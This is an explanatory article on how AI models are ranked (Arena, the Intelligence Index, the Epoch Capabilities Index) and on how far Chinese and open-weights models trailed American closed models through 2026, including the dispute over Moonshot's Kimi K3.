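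Votes measure whether people like an answer, which fixed tests do not. They are therefore a poor guide to tasks where a visitor can't easily check the result, such as a legal analysis or a long calculation. They are a better guide to programming, because visitors can try out what the model has built. In July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web-development ranking, ahead of every closed model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It was third on the Intelligence Index.

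### Putting old and new models on one scale

Neither method is good at comparing models from different years. Artificial Analysis runs each new version of its index on only some of the older models. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 2 November, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page on the firm's site but only 15 had a total for version 5. Globaia, a site that had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this reason.

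The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve relating capability to score is the same one Arena uses, with a benchmark in place of the rival model. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from every result it has collected. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results indicate how much harder the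 new one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and uses it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. As a rough guide, Epoch AI said when it launched the scale that five points corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. According to Globaia, the highest score for a model of any kind rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026.

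Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released in July 2025, an ECI score of 145.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, 145.1. Both scores are uncertain, and the difference is far too small to show which model is better. On version 3 of the Intelligence Index, by contrast, Kimi K2 Thinking clearly took the lead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an ECI score of 139.6, 5.7 points below the Qwen model released eleven days earlier. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that gap is a little more than one doubling of the time horizon. The gpt-oss score is uncertain too, but the ECI gives much better grounds for saying that China led in August 2025 than for saying which Chinese lab led that November.

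The ECI has weaknesses too. It assigns each model one level of ability, so it can't show that a model is strong in mathematics and weak in office work. It also takes benchmark results as given, so if a lab has trained its model towards well-known public tests, the model's score will be too high and the statistical fitting won't reveal this. Past scores can also change, because Epoch AI updates the estimates as results come in.

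Artificial Analysis adopted item response theory in autumn 2026 for its Progress Index, which estimates general capability from the firm's own tests. The firm's *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for its charts of countries and open-weights models over time, and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Progress Index scores for twelve entries in its large open-weights category, which covers models with more than 150 billion parameters. All twelve came from nine Chinese labs, with one DeepSeek model appearing twice at different settings. Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 341, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 327. The other ten scored between 318 and 324, so the order below second place means little. Inkling 2 Small, from the American lab Thinking Machines, was large enough for the list and had narrowly beaten MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Intelligence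 Index, but it did not appear. Either the two indexes rank these models differently or the list was incomplete.

By 3 December, when Raschka compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's new Ergo, Kimi's score had fallen four points to 337. The weights had not changed, so the firm had probably re-estimated the scale. This makes Ergo's score of 323 hard to rank. Ergo would tie for fourth with GLM-5.3 on the November scores, or for second with Hy4 if the other models also lost four points. Kimi is first by a wide margin in either case. The Progress Index draws on the same firm's tests as the Intelligence Index, so their agreement that Kimi leads is weaker evidence than a matching result from Arena or Epoch AI would be.

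## What the lead says about the gap between the United States and China

Chinese labs have had the best open-weights model for almost all of the past two years, but the best model of any kind has usually been American. Epoch AI found that every model to top its Capabilities Index (ECI) between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Both can be true because Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi release the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. A ranking of open models therefore compares the best Chinese models with American ones that are far from their country's best.

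### Three gaps in November 2026

The table shows the size of this effect in mid-November, using scores from version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

| Comparison | Models | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model and best American open model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling 2 Small | 46, 31 | China ahead by 15 |
| Best open model and best closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon | 46, 59 | Closed ahead by 13 |
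| Best Chinese model and best American model of any kind | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon | 46, 59 | United States ahead by 13 |

The last two results are the same because Kimi was both the best open model and the best Chinese one. The American lead was probably slightly larger than 13 points, since Google's next model scored a little higher than Carbon.

America's best open model scored 28 points below its best closed one, which is why the United States could be 13 points ahead of China overall but 15 behind in open models. Four other closed American models also beat Kimi, with scores from 49 to 58. If Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had published the weights of any of these five closed models, the United States would have taken first place among open models without any improvement in American AI. Amazon's Ergo has since narrowed the gap in open models, but Kimi is still first.

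The ranking would understate China's position if a Chinese lab kept its best model closed. Alibaba did this for years with its Max models, but they were hardly better than the open ones, so the open ranking has missed little of what Chinese labs can do. On Epoch AI's ECI, Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, the same as an open Qwen model from two months earlier. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 151.6. Epoch AI later put Qwen3.7-Max half a point above the open GLM-5.2, but Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, ranked it below GLM-5.2.

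### How many months behind

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into a lag in months by finding how long ago the leaders passed the followers' current level. Epoch AI has done this on the ECI for the United States and China, and for open and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Two more estimates cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. One is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the other is an October finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

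| Source | Comparison | Tests | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American | ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 by a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Chinese behind American | Five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
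| CAISI | Chinese behind American | Four subject areas | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Open behind closed | Cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's average lag for China is more than twice its first average for open models, although the two cover nearly the same years. This is because China started much further back. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, and in that period Meta's Llama models kept open models closer to the frontier. The average also doesn't show the lag at the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. That lag was about eight months, the same as CAISI found for DeepSeek the following spring.

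The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI refitted the ECI many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This test is lenient because an open model can pass even when it is probably worse. It also favours models with few test results, because their scores are less certain. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

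### Public and private tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

| Benchmark | Subject | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
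| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Programming | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek kept up on the first three tests and fell well behind on the other three. Labs can train towards public tests, which probably explains part of the difference, but DeepSeek also did badly on the cyber test, which is public. Another reason is that the science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the leading models, since a model that scores 97% has almost no room to show it is better than one that scores 92%.

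CAISI used item response theory to combine the results, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall rating was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1260. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times DeepSeek's.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. Both steps make it less likely that CAISI, an American government agency, favoured American labs. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 showed the same pattern. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, and both lags had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some of the older scores in that analysis came from the labs themselves, and several of the private tests were only partly private.

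GLM-5.2 showed a similar difference. Z.ai said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it two months behind at most. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 the best open model at the time, and it may well have been, but it did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on this test.

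### Cyber skills

UK AISI's estimate is a range because the institute used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up.

UK AISI warned that this might not continue, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Epoch AI's October result put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about March or April, which suggests that open models had at best just matched those advances. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

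### What release dates and hosting leave out

All these estimates use the dates labs made their models public, but labs often have a model for some time before that. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later. Claude Fable 5, which has a similar estimated ECI score, wasn't generally available until June. A lag measured from Fable 5's release could therefore be more than three months too short.

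Chinese labs also test models before release, so only the difference in waiting times matters. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American labs adds about a month. For a few models, such as Mythos, the difference is probably larger.

Poor hosting has the opposite effect and makes the lag look too long. Testers with private questions often avoid a Chinese developer's own service, to stop the questions leaking, and use another company's copy of the model. If that company has set the model up badly, it scores too low. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. Even there, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the open models.

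### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena's front-end coding ranking, where K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Chamber's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

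The Intelligence Index gave this view some support. The only models ranked above K3 were Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old.

Lambert also thought K3 was a true frontier model, but estimated, from informed judgement rather than calculation, that the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months from a debated six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, most likely six, and expected K3 to be less useful in practice than its benchmark scores implied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of Moonshot's main rivals, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks.

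The lag that scaling01 calculates depends heavily on the choice of index. For each index, scaling01 takes the American models scoring just below and just above K3 and counts the months since each came out. The lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated its ECI from early test results, some of them Moonshot's own. The estimate is 155.5, with an uncertainty range of 153.9 to 158.2.

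K3 did worse on the ECI partly because of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot had reported results on 35 benchmarks at the launch. Of these, 24 tested vision or tool use, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

If past trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, since each is based on a few leading models and the current pace may not continue.

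Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found a clear gap in cyber skills between K3 and the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never wrote an attack that could run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, however, and completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

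Fedasiuk's case is therefore strongest for programming and office work. Across a wider range of tests, a lag of four to six months is more plausible. There is a similar disagreement over the successor, K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts its lag at 64 days on the Progress Index, but the gap on the Intelligence Index is 13 points.

### What could move the lead

#### Computing power

Days before K3's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* contrasted this claim with what Moonshot had achieved with roughly 300 employees.

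The open lead has not gone to the lab that used the most computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek trained V3 with about an eleventh as many, and V3 scored 132 on the ECI to Llama's 128. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Alibaba model that beat it in 2025 took almost equal amounts of computing power to train. American labs had far more computing power than they chose to use for open models. By a more speculative estimate, GPT-5 took more than ten times as much as either of those two models.

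A shortage could still slow the Chinese labs down, especially as they gain customers. Lambert notes they have been able to devote a larger share of their chips to training because fewer people were using their models. After K3 came out, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscriptions. If it has to use more chips to serve customers, it will have fewer for training. More efficient training would help, and Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of computing as K2 did.

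#### Distillation

American labs and the White House accuse Chinese labs of training on the answers of American models on a massive scale. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, McGuire argued that this lets a company skip a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. McGuire also pointed out that K3's answers often identify it as Claude. That is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the web is full of Claude's answers and any lab may collect them by accident.

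Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. His main reason is the quality of the model, which he attributes to Moonshot's skill in data, architecture and training. In a separate analysis, scaling01 credits distillation with some of China's progress but can't say how much. Chinese labs have gained faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025. That would be consistent with large-scale distillation, but also with tuning to the tests, or with the fact that it is easier to repeat an advance than to make it first.

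If distillation matters a great deal, American labs could lengthen the lag by blocking access to their models. That would not necessarily give the United States the lead in open models, because its best open models would still have to beat China's.

#### Release policy

The Chinese lead would shrink quickly if Moonshot kept its next model closed, since its nearest Chinese rival is only about as good as the best American open models. Lambert says Chinese labs have published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, particularly in Silicon Valley. A lab with plenty of paying customers needs these less.

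For now, Chinese policy favours openness. In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping committed the country to open-source AI at the World AI Conference. Within days, Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8, though it had previously kept models of that size closed. Lambert infers that the government does not think current models are dangerous enough to keep closed. The government might decide differently about stronger models.

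The American companies Amazon, Meta and Thinking Machines have all released large open models since the summer, and Ergo is the closest yet to Kimi. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could retake first place sooner by publishing a model they already sell, or a smaller one distilled from it, but a strong free model would reduce what they can charge for their closed ones.
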